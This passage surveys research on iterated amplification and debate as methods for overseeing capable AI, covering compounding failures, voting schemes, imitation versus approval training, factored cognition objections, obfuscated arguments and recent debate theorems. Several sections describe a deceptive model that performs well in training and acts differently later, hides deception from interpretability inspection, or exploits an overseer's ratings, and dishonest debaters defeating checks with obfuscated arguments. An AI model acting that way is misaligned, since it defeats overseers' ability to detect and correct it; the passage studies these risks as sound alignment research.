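By 2018 Christiano was working on this part of the programme more than any other. He still had no general way to make an AI system describe its reasoning in terms people could follow, and no guarantee that such a description would be true.

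### How failures grow through the layers

Even without an agent that looks for mistakes, small failure rates can add up. Suppose a helper fails on 0.1% of inputs, and the overseer's judgment uses 50 calls to such helpers and is spoiled if any call fails. If the failures are independent, all 50 calls succeed with probability 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95.1%, so the judgment fails about 4.9% of the time. If training then produces a new helper that fails as often as this judgment did, a second judgment that uses 50 calls to the new helper fails about 92% of the time.

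A real group would do better than this if the person at the top noticed some of the bad answers. But Christiano wrote that cascading failures could well be fatal to the idea of building a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones.

In October 2016 he proposed a remedy similar to the standard computing method of running a calculation three times and accepting the majority's answer. Three copies of the agent discuss the decision, and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for all the proposals it finds acceptable, and the program picks at random from those with the most votes. If two good copies can always recognise each other's proposals, the group fails only when at least two copies fail together. If each copy fails 0.1% of the time, that happens about three times in a million. The two layers in the illustration contain 2,500 basic calls, and if a vote protected each of them, the final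 judgment would fail about 0.75% of the time instead of 92%.

Christiano described several ways this differs from repeating a calculation. Unlike a sum, a decision may have many right answers. If 99 answers are good and one is bad, and copies with different good answers have no way to agree, voting can't bring the failure rate below 1%. A series of decisions is harder still, because each copy may have its own plan. If one copy's first move is chosen, the others can't take over if that copy later fails, so the copies need to work out a shared plan first.

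The copies must also be about equally capable. If the bad copy is much smarter than the others, it can steer them towards flaws too subtle for them to see. Arguing and voting also take time that the copies could spend on the problem.

The last difficulty creates a trade-off, because amplification raises ability and the number of failures, while voting lowers both. Let amplification raise ability by Δ′ and multiply the failure rate by R′, and let voting lower ability by Δ and divide the failure rate by R. Undoing the extra failures from one round of amplification takes log R′ / log R rounds of voting. The system makes progress only if

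Δ′ > Δ × (log R′ / log R).

If amplification multiplies failures by 49 and voting divides them by 7, for example, each round of amplification needs two rounds of voting to offset the added failures. Amplification must also add more ability than the voting removes. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but not certain, that some procedure would meet this condition.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

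Voting works when failures are independent, but the helpers in iterated amplification are copies of one model. If the model has learned something false about bridge construction, three copies voting on a question about it will tend to make the same mistake. Suppose each copy has a 90% chance of failing on that question. Even if their answers vary independently around that rate, at least two of the three will fail about 97% of the time, so voting makes the result worse than using a single copy.

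*Diverse Randomized Agents Vote to Win* reaches a similar result in a mathematical model of voting among programs that play the board game Go. A diverse team approaches perfect play as it grows, but a team made up of copies of any single program must keep making a significant number of mistakes. Adding copies reduces the random part of the error but not the bias they share. Training several different models would help to the extent that they make different mistakes.

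Christiano treated failures shared by all copies of an agent as a separate problem. He defined an attack as an input that makes an agent stop cooperating, such as a clever argument that persuades it to sabotage the group. Showing the argument to ten copies doesn't help, because it persuades all of them. He proposed breaking each question into pieces too simple to contain an attack, so that no copy sees the whole argument.

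Christiano measured the complexity of a question by how unlikely a person would be to come up with it at random. If that probability is µ, the complexity is −log µ, so a question with a probability of one in 1,024 has a complexity of 10 bits. Subquestions can be simpler than the question they came from, because many different questions lead to them. For example, "When did this happen?" might come up when someone asks whether an event caused the Great Depression or was a consequence of the Spanish flu. Christiano roughly estimated that if each question has 16 subquestions, each subquestion must leave out about five bits of information about the original for complexity to fall.

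People could check the simplest questions directly. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions would contain no attack on a careful overseer, and quite unsafe assuming it for 10³⁰. He didn't know where between those numbers attacks would begin to appear, and he was sure his definition of complexity was not yet right. The method also removes only weaknesses that came from the human, so splitting a question does not remove a blind spot that training gives every copy of the model.

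### Imitation or approval

ALBA trains each agent on the overseer's approval, while the main version of iterated amplification in the 2018 paper trains the model to imitate the overseer's answers. This difference affects how mistakes pass from one round to the next.

Suppose the overseer fails at random 1% of the time. A model that imitates it perfectly will also fail 1% of the time. If a model instead maximises approval on a scale from 0 to 1, the failures change the expected rating of each action by at most 0.01, so a disastrous action still has a much lower expected rating than a good one. Christiano regarded this as a kind of protection built into approval. This protection disappears when the failures depend on the action, because the model can then search for actions that cause them.

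In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) compares imitation with approval by asking what each would produce given unlimited data, model capacity and training time. Imitation would lead towards HCH, the endless tree of humans consulting copies of themselves. People make all the decisions in that tree, so one can at least reason about what they would do and give them careful instructions. Approval would lead to a tree in which humans alternate with models, and each model maximises the approval of a human who consults another such model. To show that this tree is safe, someone would have to predict the behaviour of arbitrary models at every level, any of which might have learned to exploit the ratings.

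One version of approval would lead back to HCH. In this version, the human writes an answer before seeing the model's, then rates how close the two are. In earlier work, Hubinger doubted that this would be safe, because seeing the model's answer could change how the human thinks about the comparison.

Imitation works only if the model can do what it is imitating. Christiano worried mainly that the amplified overseer would eventually do things the model could not. A model that can't construct a proof might copy the length and style of the overseer's proofs and leave out the reasoning, because that is the closest match it can manage. Training for approval would instead reward the most useful answer within the model's ability, perhaps a partial proof or an admission that it was stuck. Wei Dai suggested that the overseer could simplify its answers, as a teacher does for a child, and make them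 harder as the model improves.

Christiano worked out a similar idea in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. Hugh and Arthur both carry out a task, and a second AI system, Eva, guesses who produced which result. Arthur tries to make Eva mistake its work for Hugh's. Hugh has to succeed at the task, but otherwise tries to make his work look like Arthur's. Training never rewards Arthur for the effect of its work on the world. Arthur can learn whatever both of them can do without Eva being able to tell their work apart, which may be very little. If Hugh could only walk and Arthur could only crawl, neither could teach the other to move. Eva would also have to explain how it tells their work apart, so that Hugh could adjust.

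In the same essay, Christiano judged approval better suited to weak systems, which are unlikely to fool the user, and imitation better suited to systems strong enough to copy human behaviour. Real systems have uneven abilities, so one might be able to manipulate a person without being able to imitate one. In his related essay *Imitation and justification*, he wrote that imitation has most of the advantages of approval and very little risk of perverse results, but conceded that imitating a person may be harder than solving the problem.

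In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject all six of the published arguments they examine that a very advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction. Their conclusion is about systems that imitate humans, but in iterated amplification the model also imitates the earlier models that helped the human, including those models' faults.

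Christiano and Ought nevertheless moved towards approval. One reason was that an overseer could be too capable for a model to imitate. Another was the common observation that people can judge work better than they can produce it. Hubinger thought that training on people's judgments could be more efficient and let models offer ideas no human would have had. But models could also offer convincing ideas that were useless, and if the flaws took years to show, approval would look better than it was. Ought also had a practical reason, which was that experiments are easier to run when people judge answers than when they have to write them from scratch. Saunders, posting as William_S, still preferred imitation wherever it was feasible.

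Wei Dai's concern that training for approval would find flaws in the overseer also applied here. Christiano suggested keeping the model close to what imitation would have produced, but thought the overseer's weaknesses had to be fixed anyway, because a competitive system needs to search for highly rated actions when it is in use, and the people in the tree also do some searching. Wei Dai answered that an overseer can adapt its search to the situation, for instance by testing fewer candidates when a strange one might mislead it, while a training algorithm searches blindly within limits set beforehand. This is a good reason to prefer imitation for tasks that need little search, but for other tasks both methods need an overseer that can withstand the search.

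### The action, the judgment and the agent's own reasoning

Suppose the agent designs a transit line and an amplified overseer rates the design. Supervision could apply to the design, the overseer's reasoning about it, or the agent's reasoning when producing it.

Under the original rule, Hugh rates the design. Amplification also lets people inspect how the design was judged, by reading the subquestions and their answers. But the subquestions don't reveal the agent's own reasoning, which takes place inside a neural network. If the network has learned that the ground under one station is unstable, the overseer will find out only if a helper asks about the ground and gets a true answer. People can therefore supervise the judgment well and still have no idea why the agent chose that design.

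This matters most if the agent behaves well because it expects someone to check. Hubinger distinguishes outer alignment, which is whether people would like a model that pursued the training objective, from inner alignment, which is whether training produces such a model. The two lemmas mostly concern outer alignment. A deceptive model could give excellent answers throughout training and act differently later, and ratings of its answers would not distinguish it from an honest one.

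Hubinger's proposals therefore have the amplified overseer separately inspect the model's internal workings, using tools for interpreting neural networks. In one version, the overseer inspects the model each time it is about to become the new helper. By then, the model may already have become deceptive and learned to hide it. In another version, called relaxed adversarial training, the overseer estimates how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe, and training continually pushes that estimate down. This might stop deception from developing, but it might also favor models that pass inspection because their workings are hard to read.

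The inspector's one advantage is that it is at least as strong as the target the model learned to imitate. But the model may become stronger than its target by finding a more compact way to do the same work, and hiding a deception may be easier than finding one. Training for approval could make inspection harder by rewarding the model for fooling the overseer, or easier by producing helpers that give the overseer better information.

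### Armstrong's objection

In his critique *ALBA*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that the induction failed for a more basic reason. He thought "aligned" has no meaning independent of an agent's ability, so it makes no sense to say that an agent stays aligned as its ability grows.

Armstrong's example is a reward function *r* that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in a few unusual ones that people have thought of. The human trains the first agent on *r*, and every later overseer passes *r* on unchanged. Eventually one agent is powerful enough to take over. It pushes the world into circumstances nobody considered, where *r* no longer matches what people want, and keeps maximising *r*. Because the goal never changed, Armstrong could say that alignment failed at the last agent, at the first one, or at the human who started the series.

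Christiano replied that by "aligned" he meant that an agent tries its best to do what people want, whatever the input, and that how well it succeeds is a separate question of ability. An agent that chose *r* for its successor, when people would clearly rather stay in control, would not be doing its best for them. Armstrong answered that people are easy to manipulate and would probably not notice the conflict until they felt its effects. Establishing what they really want seemed to him the central problem. Christiano said he didn't know what Armstrong really wanted even in everyday matters, but could still try to help him get it, and could do the same for an alien with a mind nothing like his own.

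Under this reply, whether an agent is aligned doesn't depend on its ability. But training an aligned agent is still demanding, because one that tries to help on familiar inputs may do something else on unfamiliar ones. Christiano conceded that a learning system might generalise catastrophically, and Armstrong said that this probably summed up his whole objection. Christiano saw this as a general problem of making machine learning reliable, which researchers could work on separately from the choice of reward. Armstrong disagreed, arguing that ALBA would be needlessly complicated if there were nothing wrong with the reward.

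### Plausibility and proof

*Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* criticises the standard of argument throughout. It is plausible that the group is more able than its members, that oversight can be informed, and that testers can find dangerous failures, but none of these beliefs comes with a model detailed enough to support a proof. Analysing the bootstrapping step formally would require a theory of reasoners with limited time and computing power under which HCH works, and nobody had one. A researcher would then also have to show that humans fit the theory.

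In the discussion that followed, a commenter doubted that anyone could justify confidence in a process with an opaque machine-learned component. Christiano compared the component to a toaster. He would use a working toaster if he had watched an engineer less capable than him in every respect build it, even without a philosophical account of how engineers design toasters. The commenter thought a computer chip with hidden faults was a better comparison, because a toaster does not carry out anyone's reasoning. The toaster example also assumes that the observer can follow everything the engineer does, which informed oversight has yet to achieve.

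Christiano expected that researchers could analyse all three parts of the method with a realistic amount of philosophical progress. He was aiming for an argument from plausible assumptions about how people and learning systems behave, backed by very good evidence for those assumptions, and did not expect a formal proof.

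## Arguments over whether hard thinking can be divided

The bootstrapping lemma assumes that copies of an assistant can achieve more together than one copy can alone. The group has to reach conclusions that no member could reach alone, not just finish sooner, even though each member sees only a small part of the problem. Several researchers doubted that people, or systems trained to think like them, could do this.

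### The factored cognition hypothesis

In April and May 2018, Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought gave talks about a project called Factored Cognition. Its hypothesis is that people can solve hard problems by combining many small pieces of thinking, each done by someone who knows little about the rest. Stuhlmüller treated this as an open question and wanted to know which kinds of thinking people could break up, and whether the combined system would run into a limit.

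In his design, a person receives a question and a short time to work on it, such as 15 minutes. They can answer it or ask subquestions, and a different person answers each subquestion in the same way. As in meta-execution, each person receives a budget to divide among their subquestions. Nobody carries knowledge from one question to another, so the group can use only what its members write down.

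A group of people who each work for a short session can run any computer program, because each person can carry out one instruction. So if the group fails at a problem, it is because its members could not come up with the right program while working in short sessions.

Arithmetic is an easy case, since people can break a long multiplication into shorter ones. Stuhlmüller's hard case was a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A normal reader would have built up concepts and intuitions over weeks of earlier exercises. A group of strangers with 15 minutes each would have to replace these with written notes, and he wasn't sure how. One idea was to ask one person how to approach the problem and then another to carry out the approach. The group could spend more of its time on the first question when the obvious approach was poor.

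Stuhlmüller accepted that solving a problem by dividing it might take exponentially more work than solving it normally. He compared the project to early AI research, which tried to write out the rules of reasoning by hand and largely failed. He thought the difference was that nobody would have to run the full tree of subproblems, because a trained model would learn to approximate its answers.

A reader asked why the pieces had to be so small. If the model trains only on the original question and the final answer, it never sees the steps, and a few experts talking normally could produce the same answer with less effort. The objection is fair for questions that a few experts can answer, but small pieces are useful when a question is too big for them, or when a person who sees too much at once might be misled.

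Amplified approval works only if the hypothesis holds for judgment. Suppose the overseer, H, must rate a transit system design. If H can split the rating into questions whose answers combine into a better rating, H can supervise a more capable designer. If a good rating depends on an overall grasp that no set of short answers can convey, H and a thousand helpers will rate the design no better than H alone. The agent then stays at the limit Christiano described in 2014.

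Christiano suspected that producing a design is only superficially harder to divide than judging one, because a group that can evaluate arguments can also produce them by proposing candidates and keeping the good ones.

### Capability amplification and its obstructions

Christiano described the general problem in *Capability amplification*, which he wrote in October 2016 and reposted in 2019. Capability amplification means using a policy A as many times as necessary to carry out a better policy, A⁺, where a policy is a rule that gives an output for every input.

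In his example, A can't say whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. A person asks A how to measure solubility, then how much of each substance dissolves in a litre of water. A answers 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar, so the person replies that sugar is about six times as soluble, an answer A could not have given alone.

The aim is to reach every policy that developers could build, starting from one that does nothing. Policy C is reachable from policy A if a chain of policies leads from A to C in which each policy, once amplified, is at least as good as the next. One reader pointed out that a worse policy may sometimes amplify better than a good one. A chain could therefore exist without anyone knowing which policy to pick at each step.

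An obstruction divides the possible policies into a lower and an upper set, where no chain of amplification steps can turn a policy in the lower set into one as good as any policy in the upper set. Christiano wanted researchers to look for obstructions and for ways around them at the same time.

He gave an artificial example that certainly is one. Suppose his brain stores a random answer, yes or no, for every possible sequence of bits. The only way to learn an answer is to read him the sequence at one bit per second. If the amplification procedure lasts a day, or 86,400 seconds, no group of copies, however large, can find the answer for a sequence of 86,401 bits, because they all have the same time limit.

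How much this matters depends on what the answers are about. If they are random bits, nobody needs them. If they are details of what a person values, an assistant could manage without them for a while, as long as it avoided terrible outcomes and left people in control. But if they help make accurate predictions, a rival system that has them will do better.

In another example, closer to real work, a group has to write a very good textbook on general relativity, but each member has one day and has never seen calculus. There may be nothing a person could read in a day that would make them understand the theory, in which case the group would have to write correct sentences about relativity without any member understanding it. Christiano wrote that this sounded like a hard problem and offered no solution.

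### Why a little help might be enough

The group can be very wasteful, because distillation makes the next assistant fast again. Christiano imagined a policy that runs in one second and an amplified version that takes up to a day, or 86,400 times as long.

If each round raises ability by 10% on some scale, after any losses in training, ability after 25 rounds is about 11 times its starting value. If each gain is instead half the previous one (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), ability never rises by more than about 21% in total, however many rounds the developers run. Small gains are enough only if they continue, so obstructions that stop them matter more than waste that makes each one smaller.

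In the exchange with Yudkowsky described below, Christiano said that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom a method, because developers would choose faster, less safe systems. His case therefore depends on distillation removing nearly all of the extra work from the final model.

He called the problem less tractable than the others he had set out, and advised most machine-learning researchers interested in alignment to work on something else. He also thought it might contain the hardest part of alignment, even though the group starts with a slightly weaker policy and has plenty of time. Rohin Shah, commenting on the essay, thought the extra time was the advantage that mattered.

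### Yudkowsky: many short lives may not add up to a scientist

Yudkowsky wrote a long critique in March 2018, and Christiano replied point by point. Yudkowsky asked how the group could learn a new field if each copy lived for one day, started out knowing only arithmetic and could learn algebra by evening. He asked how a series of such copies would invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses information about how the slope of the error changes. He chose this example because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would explain it well enough for an engineer to use.

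Yudkowsky saw one way for the group to succeed. The copies could follow instructions they didn't understand, like a dog trained to operate a computer, but his Chinese room objection would then apply. A group could also store its growing knowledge in a shared memory and have each copy do a small job on it. That may overcome the one-day limit, but it is close to the arrangement that worried him.

He was also unsure that the copies would be as capable as Christiano. As he understood the plan, early copies might be less capable than an average person. He doubted that people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day would ever invent the wheel, no matter how many of them took turns.

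Yudkowsky used the game of Go to explain why more thinking might not help. In his example, a neural network chooses better moves when it runs for longer, but only up to a point. A second network could learn to predict the first one's final choice, which would save time. But if the first network's choices stop improving, nothing in either network would show that a better move exists. AlphaGo did not have this problem because the rules of Go determine who won, but amplification has no such outside check.

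Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He expected that to be enough, even if each person involved had only a short time to think. He thought the two of them disagreed about how far people can decompose thinking, and that experiments on simple tasks could settle the question.

In such an experiment, many people might each spend an hour on a subject that none of them has studied. If Yudkowsky is right, extra people will stop helping once the work needs a concept that takes longer than an hour to learn, and any group that does succeed will have followed steps its members can't explain. If Christiano is right, results will keep improving as the total time grows, and the members will be able to say why each step makes sense.

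### Wei Dai: some knowledge comes out only when a person sees the whole

Wei Dai's objection begins with the example of translation. Fluent translators can't explain most of what they do when they translate a sentence. Their knowledge lies in brain connections formed over years of reading whole sentences in context, and much of it goes unused if they see only one word at a time.

Christiano's plan to keep questions too simple to contain an attack makes this worse. He accepted that the overseer would lose some abilities, and described the plan as replacing the original overseer with an impoverished one that could respond only to the billion most common queries.

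Wei Dai was more concerned about helpfulness than about translation. To help someone, an assistant has to work out what they meant, guess what they would object to, and weigh the request against their other wishes. People do this largely by intuition too. Wei Dai expected an overseer who saw only fragments to take requests too literally and miss ambiguities.

Christiano replied with a procedure for finding the meaning of a sentence.

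1. Divide the sentence into two phrases, in every possible place.
2. For each phrase, ask for the most plausible meanings and how plausible each one is.
3. For each pair of meanings, ask what they could mean together and how plausible that is.

The helpers divide each phrase in the same way, and other helpers search a large collection of text for idioms. Wei Dai supplied a subtly ambiguous 20-word test sentence about undisciplined schoolchildren. A sentence of that length can be divided in two repeatedly, until only single words remain, in about 1.8 billion ways. If the helpers save their answers, they have to interpret only 210 different phrases, though each may have many meanings. Christiano's outline found one meaning of the sentence. He thought the helpers would probably need a very large search of the text collection to find the other.

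Wei Dai pointed out that this route requires linguistics, which may be harder to learn than translation. In 2018 machine-learning systems could translate, but as far as he knew they couldn't use linguistic theory to work out how. An assistant that had to take this route would fall behind one that learned from examples. Christiano agreed that this was a general restriction on the method. If a system notices that one phrase usually goes with another but can't understand why, it has to rely on the pattern. He said a well-meaning human assistant would do the same.

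They also discussed how the system could learn from complaints. When a customer reports a bad translation, gradient descent can adjust every parameter that contributed to it, but in a tree of questions, someone has to find the wrong answer. A commenter suggested starting from the corrected translation and asking, level by level, how the answers below should have been different. This would take about as much work as producing the original translation. Wei Dai doubted that the method would work when two large branches had each estimated how likely a meaning was, because a mistake almost anywhere in either branch could have led to the wrong choice.

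Christiano's remaining hope was that the group could learn what it lacked from outside sources, including human experts. Wei Dai replied that this would bring back the original dilemma. Long conversations with an expert might let a harmful message corrupt the expert, but short ones would miss the knowledge that comes out only in context.

An experimenter could test this by asking groups to translate the same text while varying how much of it each member sees. If Wei Dai is right, quality will fall as the pieces shrink, and adding members won't restore it. The loss should be large for idiom and tone, but small for arithmetic problems, which people already solve in explicit steps. If Christiano is right, larger groups will gradually restore the quality, though they may need an enormous number of questions.

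### Wentworth: organisations already try this and do it badly

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth published a criticism he called an uncharitable rant. He argued that companies already have strong financial reasons to divide mental work well, and that anyone who has worked in one knows how badly they do it. In his view, people who can coordinate others are scarce, and so are clean boundaries between people's jobs.

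One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. He expected a business owner with legal training to write a much better contract than the two of them together, because the owner doesn't know the law and the lawyer doesn't know what the business needs. People have faced this problem for centuries and would pay well for a solution. A commenter who had worked on hardware teams said that ten engineers could design a better device than one, but only because they constantly explained things to each other and ended up understanding much of the same material. The commenter thought a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have failed.

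Wentworth accepted that some work divides well, as on a production line. But iterated amplification has to divide nearly every problem it is given, and each of the subproblems too. A single important subproblem that can't be divided could spoil the result.

Wei Dai, who had his own doubts about the method, thought the comparison with companies was hasty, because economists attribute many organisational failures to conflicts of interest, which copies of one assistant would not have. Shah added that one model fills every position, so developers can work hard on one method of collaboration and then use it everywhere. The group can also be far larger than any company. If each copy can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of training approximate a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ copies.

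Wentworth replied that people who share goals still don't automatically know what the others know. He had worked at companies of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing but still had trouble coordinating. Another commenter gave an example from a shared house during the COVID-19 pandemic. The housemates spent hours each week negotiating rules about going out. Then they agreed that each person would pay the house $1 for every one-in-a-million chance of infection they took on. They trusted one another to report honestly, but they had needed a price to reflect the harm an outing could do to everyone else.

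He also thought that a very large tree might select for persuasive messages, whether or not they were true, even if every copy meant well. Suppose one copy ignores its question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, the copy above may pass it on, and so may the next. With enough copies, many such messages will be sent up the tree, and the most persuasive ones will get furthest.

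Wentworth found Shah's point about reusing a way of working convincing. He wrote that if this was the main advantage over a company, supporters should make it central to their proposals and test it on people.

Wentworth's argument predicts that people who work in short turns will repeat one another's work, and that when a group succeeds, it will usually be because one member solved the whole problem. He had heard roughly this from a participant in one of Ought's experiments. Shah had also predicted trouble before anyone played that game. He expected a group working in ten-minute turns to take more than 50 times as long on one hard programming problem as he would alone, but he would have been much more optimistic about 30-minute turns. His view implies that longer turns and practice at working together should improve the results a great deal, while Wentworth's argument predicts a smaller improvement.

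### Obfuscated arguments

The previous objections are about whether a group can find a good answer, but researchers testing debate discovered another difficulty for a group that only has to check one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as another way to supervise capable AI systems. Two systems defend opposite answers, and a human judges them. Each debater breaks its case into smaller claims and the opponent chooses one to dispute, until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check. The judge reads only the claims along one path down the tree.

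Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debates between people on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater can often build what they called an obfuscated argument, a large argument that both sides know is wrong although neither can find the mistake.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. An honest debater argues that the number isn't prime because it fails a reliable primality test, and offers a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says that the number has no prime factor below some value X, and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to know which. The dishonest debater can make the same objection to the honest proof, saying that some step must be wrong but that it's hard to tell which. Almost any step the judge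 checks in either argument will be correct.

In this case the honest debater could probably explain why a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor. The physics arguments had no such difference in difficulty. To build such an argument, a debater picks a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. They then argue that the claim is true and that it supports their answer. If the answer is wrong, the mistake is about equally likely to be in the claim or in the step from the claim to the answer. If the debater can repeat this ten times on every part, the mistake could be in any of 1,024 places.

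Random checks are unlikely to catch the error in a long argument that a single wrong step can ruin. If one step in a million is wrong, a judge who checks 1,000 of them has a 0.1% chance of finding it. Random checks work much better on an argument that can fail only if many steps are wrong. If a false conclusion requires errors in at least 10% of the steps, 50 checks will find at least one error about 99.5% of the time.

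Barnes and Christiano thought amplification had the same limitation. They had hoped that either method could verify any claim supported by an argument people can follow step by step, even one far too long to read in full. They now thought the argument would have to be short compared with the computation used in training, or hold up despite many errors. They believed many important decisions have no such argument. An expert may be rightly 90% confident because of long experience, yet unable to write out reasons a layperson could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the related point that an AI system's own reasoning may be short, while the version people can check is too long for the system to produce.

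If they are right, experiments with long arguments should produce honest debaters who are sure the other side is wrong but can't show where. Judges should do worse as arguments get longer. Better debaters won't solve the problem unless they also get better at finding the mistakes.

### What theorists have proved since

A 2024 protocol avoided obfuscation by making the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can check, which gives up the main benefit of splitting it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the splitting. One debater, Alice, divides her claim into subclaims. The other, Bob, estimates how likely each is to be true, and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. Human judgment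 settles the last subclaim. In each round, Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she named its direction correctly.

Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides a mistake in the same way at the next level, his estimate is off by about one point. Alice therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw she can't find herself.

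Bob can also defeat a correct argument by giving low probabilities to many of its subclaims, so an honest Alice can count on winning only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. The conclusion would reverse only if a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, no longer supported the drug, so the argument is stable with ρ = 4.

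The main theorem has two parts. With *d* levels of splitting, an honest Alice who has a stable argument, and who knows the answers to its subclaims, can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1). For any strategy Alice uses, there is also a Bob who can keep her average payoff to at most

P(Alice is right) / ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where η is a small margin. A low payoff therefore warns the developers that training has not worked. The protocol will reject some correct arguments that are not stable, but an obfuscated one no longer wins on average.

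Bob needs more computation than Alice, by a factor that includes 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims she makes at a time. This term is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so each split has to be small. The first version of the theorem also had an error in the definition of stability, which three of the researchers found and corrected. The revised paper is dated July 2026.

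*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) showed that a judge can decide a debate about a very large computation by reading only a few bits. One debater writes out every step, the other points to a mistake, and the judge checks that step. For a computation with about a million steps, the judge reads at most 23 bits. But the proof assumes all-powerful debaters, who can always find the mistake, so it doesn't solve the problem of obfuscation.

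In October 2026, Li, Xun and colleagues published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Bob can either show that Alice's conclusion depends too delicately on her subclaims, in which case she loses, or pick a subclaim to dispute. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, when fewer than half really do. At least a quarter of the papers she cites must then fail to support it, so Bob has about a one in four chance of picking a bad one at random. If she says that 50 of the 99 support it, one bad paper is enough to make her wrong, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He can instead object that her argument is too sensitive.

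This protocol works for the same class of problems as the 2025 one but gives stronger guarantees. They hold for each question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In the 2025 protocol, Bob's winning strategy could depend in complicated ways on Alice's. With three levels of 99 subclaims and ρ = 4, Bob catches a lie on average at least once in 64 attempts, even though the full tree has 970,299 claims at the bottom.

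Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if its only information about human judgment comes from answers to questions. This leaves little hope for long proofs in which every step has to be right. If a conclusion needs all *q* of its subclaims to be true, ρ equals *q*, and finding one mistake can take about as many attempts as there are steps. A better protocol would need further assumptions about how human judgments relate to one another.

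The theorems are about debate, and they assume the human answers the last small question correctly. But they imply a prediction that researchers could also test with an amplified overseer. The researchers would write two arguments of equal length, one resting on many independent studies and the other on a chain in which every step is necessary. They would then add just enough errors to each argument to make its conclusion false. An overseer who checks a few steps should usually catch the problem in the first argument and miss it in the second.

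## Machine-learning experiments on algorithmic tasks, 2018

In the first published test of iterated amplification, in October 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested whether the assistant, X, could learn to solve whole problems when its only teacher was a group that included copies of X. They set aside the dispute over whether people can break hard thinking into parts by choosing five computing problems that programmers already know how to split and using a hand-written program in place of the human, H.

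It was not obvious that this would work, because X learns from answers that it helped to produce, and those answers change as X improves. Without an outside score to correct them, early mistakes might have compounded.

### Four processes running together

The training system runs four processes in parallel.

1. It picks a question, H answers it by putting subquestions to copies of X, and the system saves the whole exchange.
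2. A second model, H′, trains on the saved exchanges until it can predict what H would ask and what H would conclude.
3. The system picks many more questions, and H′ answers them with help from X. This time the system saves only the questions and final answers.
4. X trains on these pairs, learning to go straight from the question to the answer.

H′ takes over most of H's work, but the first process has to continue throughout training. H′ has to predict how H responds to X's answers, and it needs new examples because those answers change from random at the start to mostly correct by the end.

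Every question comes with a context, such as a table of 64 entries. X reads the whole context. H and H′ learn about it only by asking "primitive questions", each about a single fact, such as one entry in the table. The system answers these itself, always correctly. If X's answers contradict one another or don't settle the question, H can reply with a question mark instead of guessing.

X processes each context once and then answers many questions about it, which made training about ten times faster. The copies of X that help H′ use a running average of X's parameters over roughly the last 1,000 training batches. This makes the target change more smoothly, and early trials suggested that it made training more stable.

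### The five tasks

The last column gives the number of times the system called on H over the whole of training.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | A table sends each of 64 items to a different place in the list. Where does an item end up after *k* moves? | Ask about half the moves, then ask about the other half from there | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | Some of 64 variables are set to a number, and each of the others depends on two earlier ones. What is the value of this variable? | Ask for the two earlier values, then look up the result of combining them | 6,000 |
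| Wildcard search | A function gives −1, 0 or 1 for every string of six bits. What do the values for all strings matching `0**1**` add up to? | Replace the first star with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Union find | Links join 64 points into separate trees, each with one labelled point. Which label is in this point's tree? | Ask for a point on the way to the label, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
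| Shortest path | One-way links connect 64 points. How many steps is it from one point to another? | Ask for the first step, ask for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |

Answering these questions by splitting them all the way down is slow. A wildcard pattern with six stars, for example, takes 64 lookups. Faster direct methods exist for all five tasks, but OpenAI explained that the researchers were pretending not to know them. X had to find its own fast method by learning only from the small steps.

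Training began with small versions of each task, such as a table of eight entries. The size increased whenever X correctly predicted at least 85% of the answers in its training data, excluding question marks, which were easy to predict. Those answers came from H′ and X, so even the decision to increase the size didn't require the true answers.

### Finding the 13th power

In permutation powering, the table is called σ, and σ¹³(*x*) is the place that item *x* reaches after 13 moves. Take a table with eight entries:

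1→4, 2→8, 3→6, 4→7, 5→3, 6→5, 7→2, 8→1.

To find σ¹³(1), H uses the fact that 13 is 6 + 6 + 1.

1. H asks X where item 1 is after six moves. X answers 4.
2. H asks X where item 4 is after six moves. X answers 7.
3. H looks up entry 7 in the table, which is 2.

H's answer is 2. In symbols, the split is σ¹³(*x*) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(*x*))). Once H′ has learned to split questions this way, it produces the same answer, and X trains on the question "item 1, 13 moves" paired with the answer "2".

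X could answer the six-move questions because it had trained on them at other times, when H′ had split each one into two three-move questions. H′ can answer a three-move question without help from X by looking up three entries in a row.

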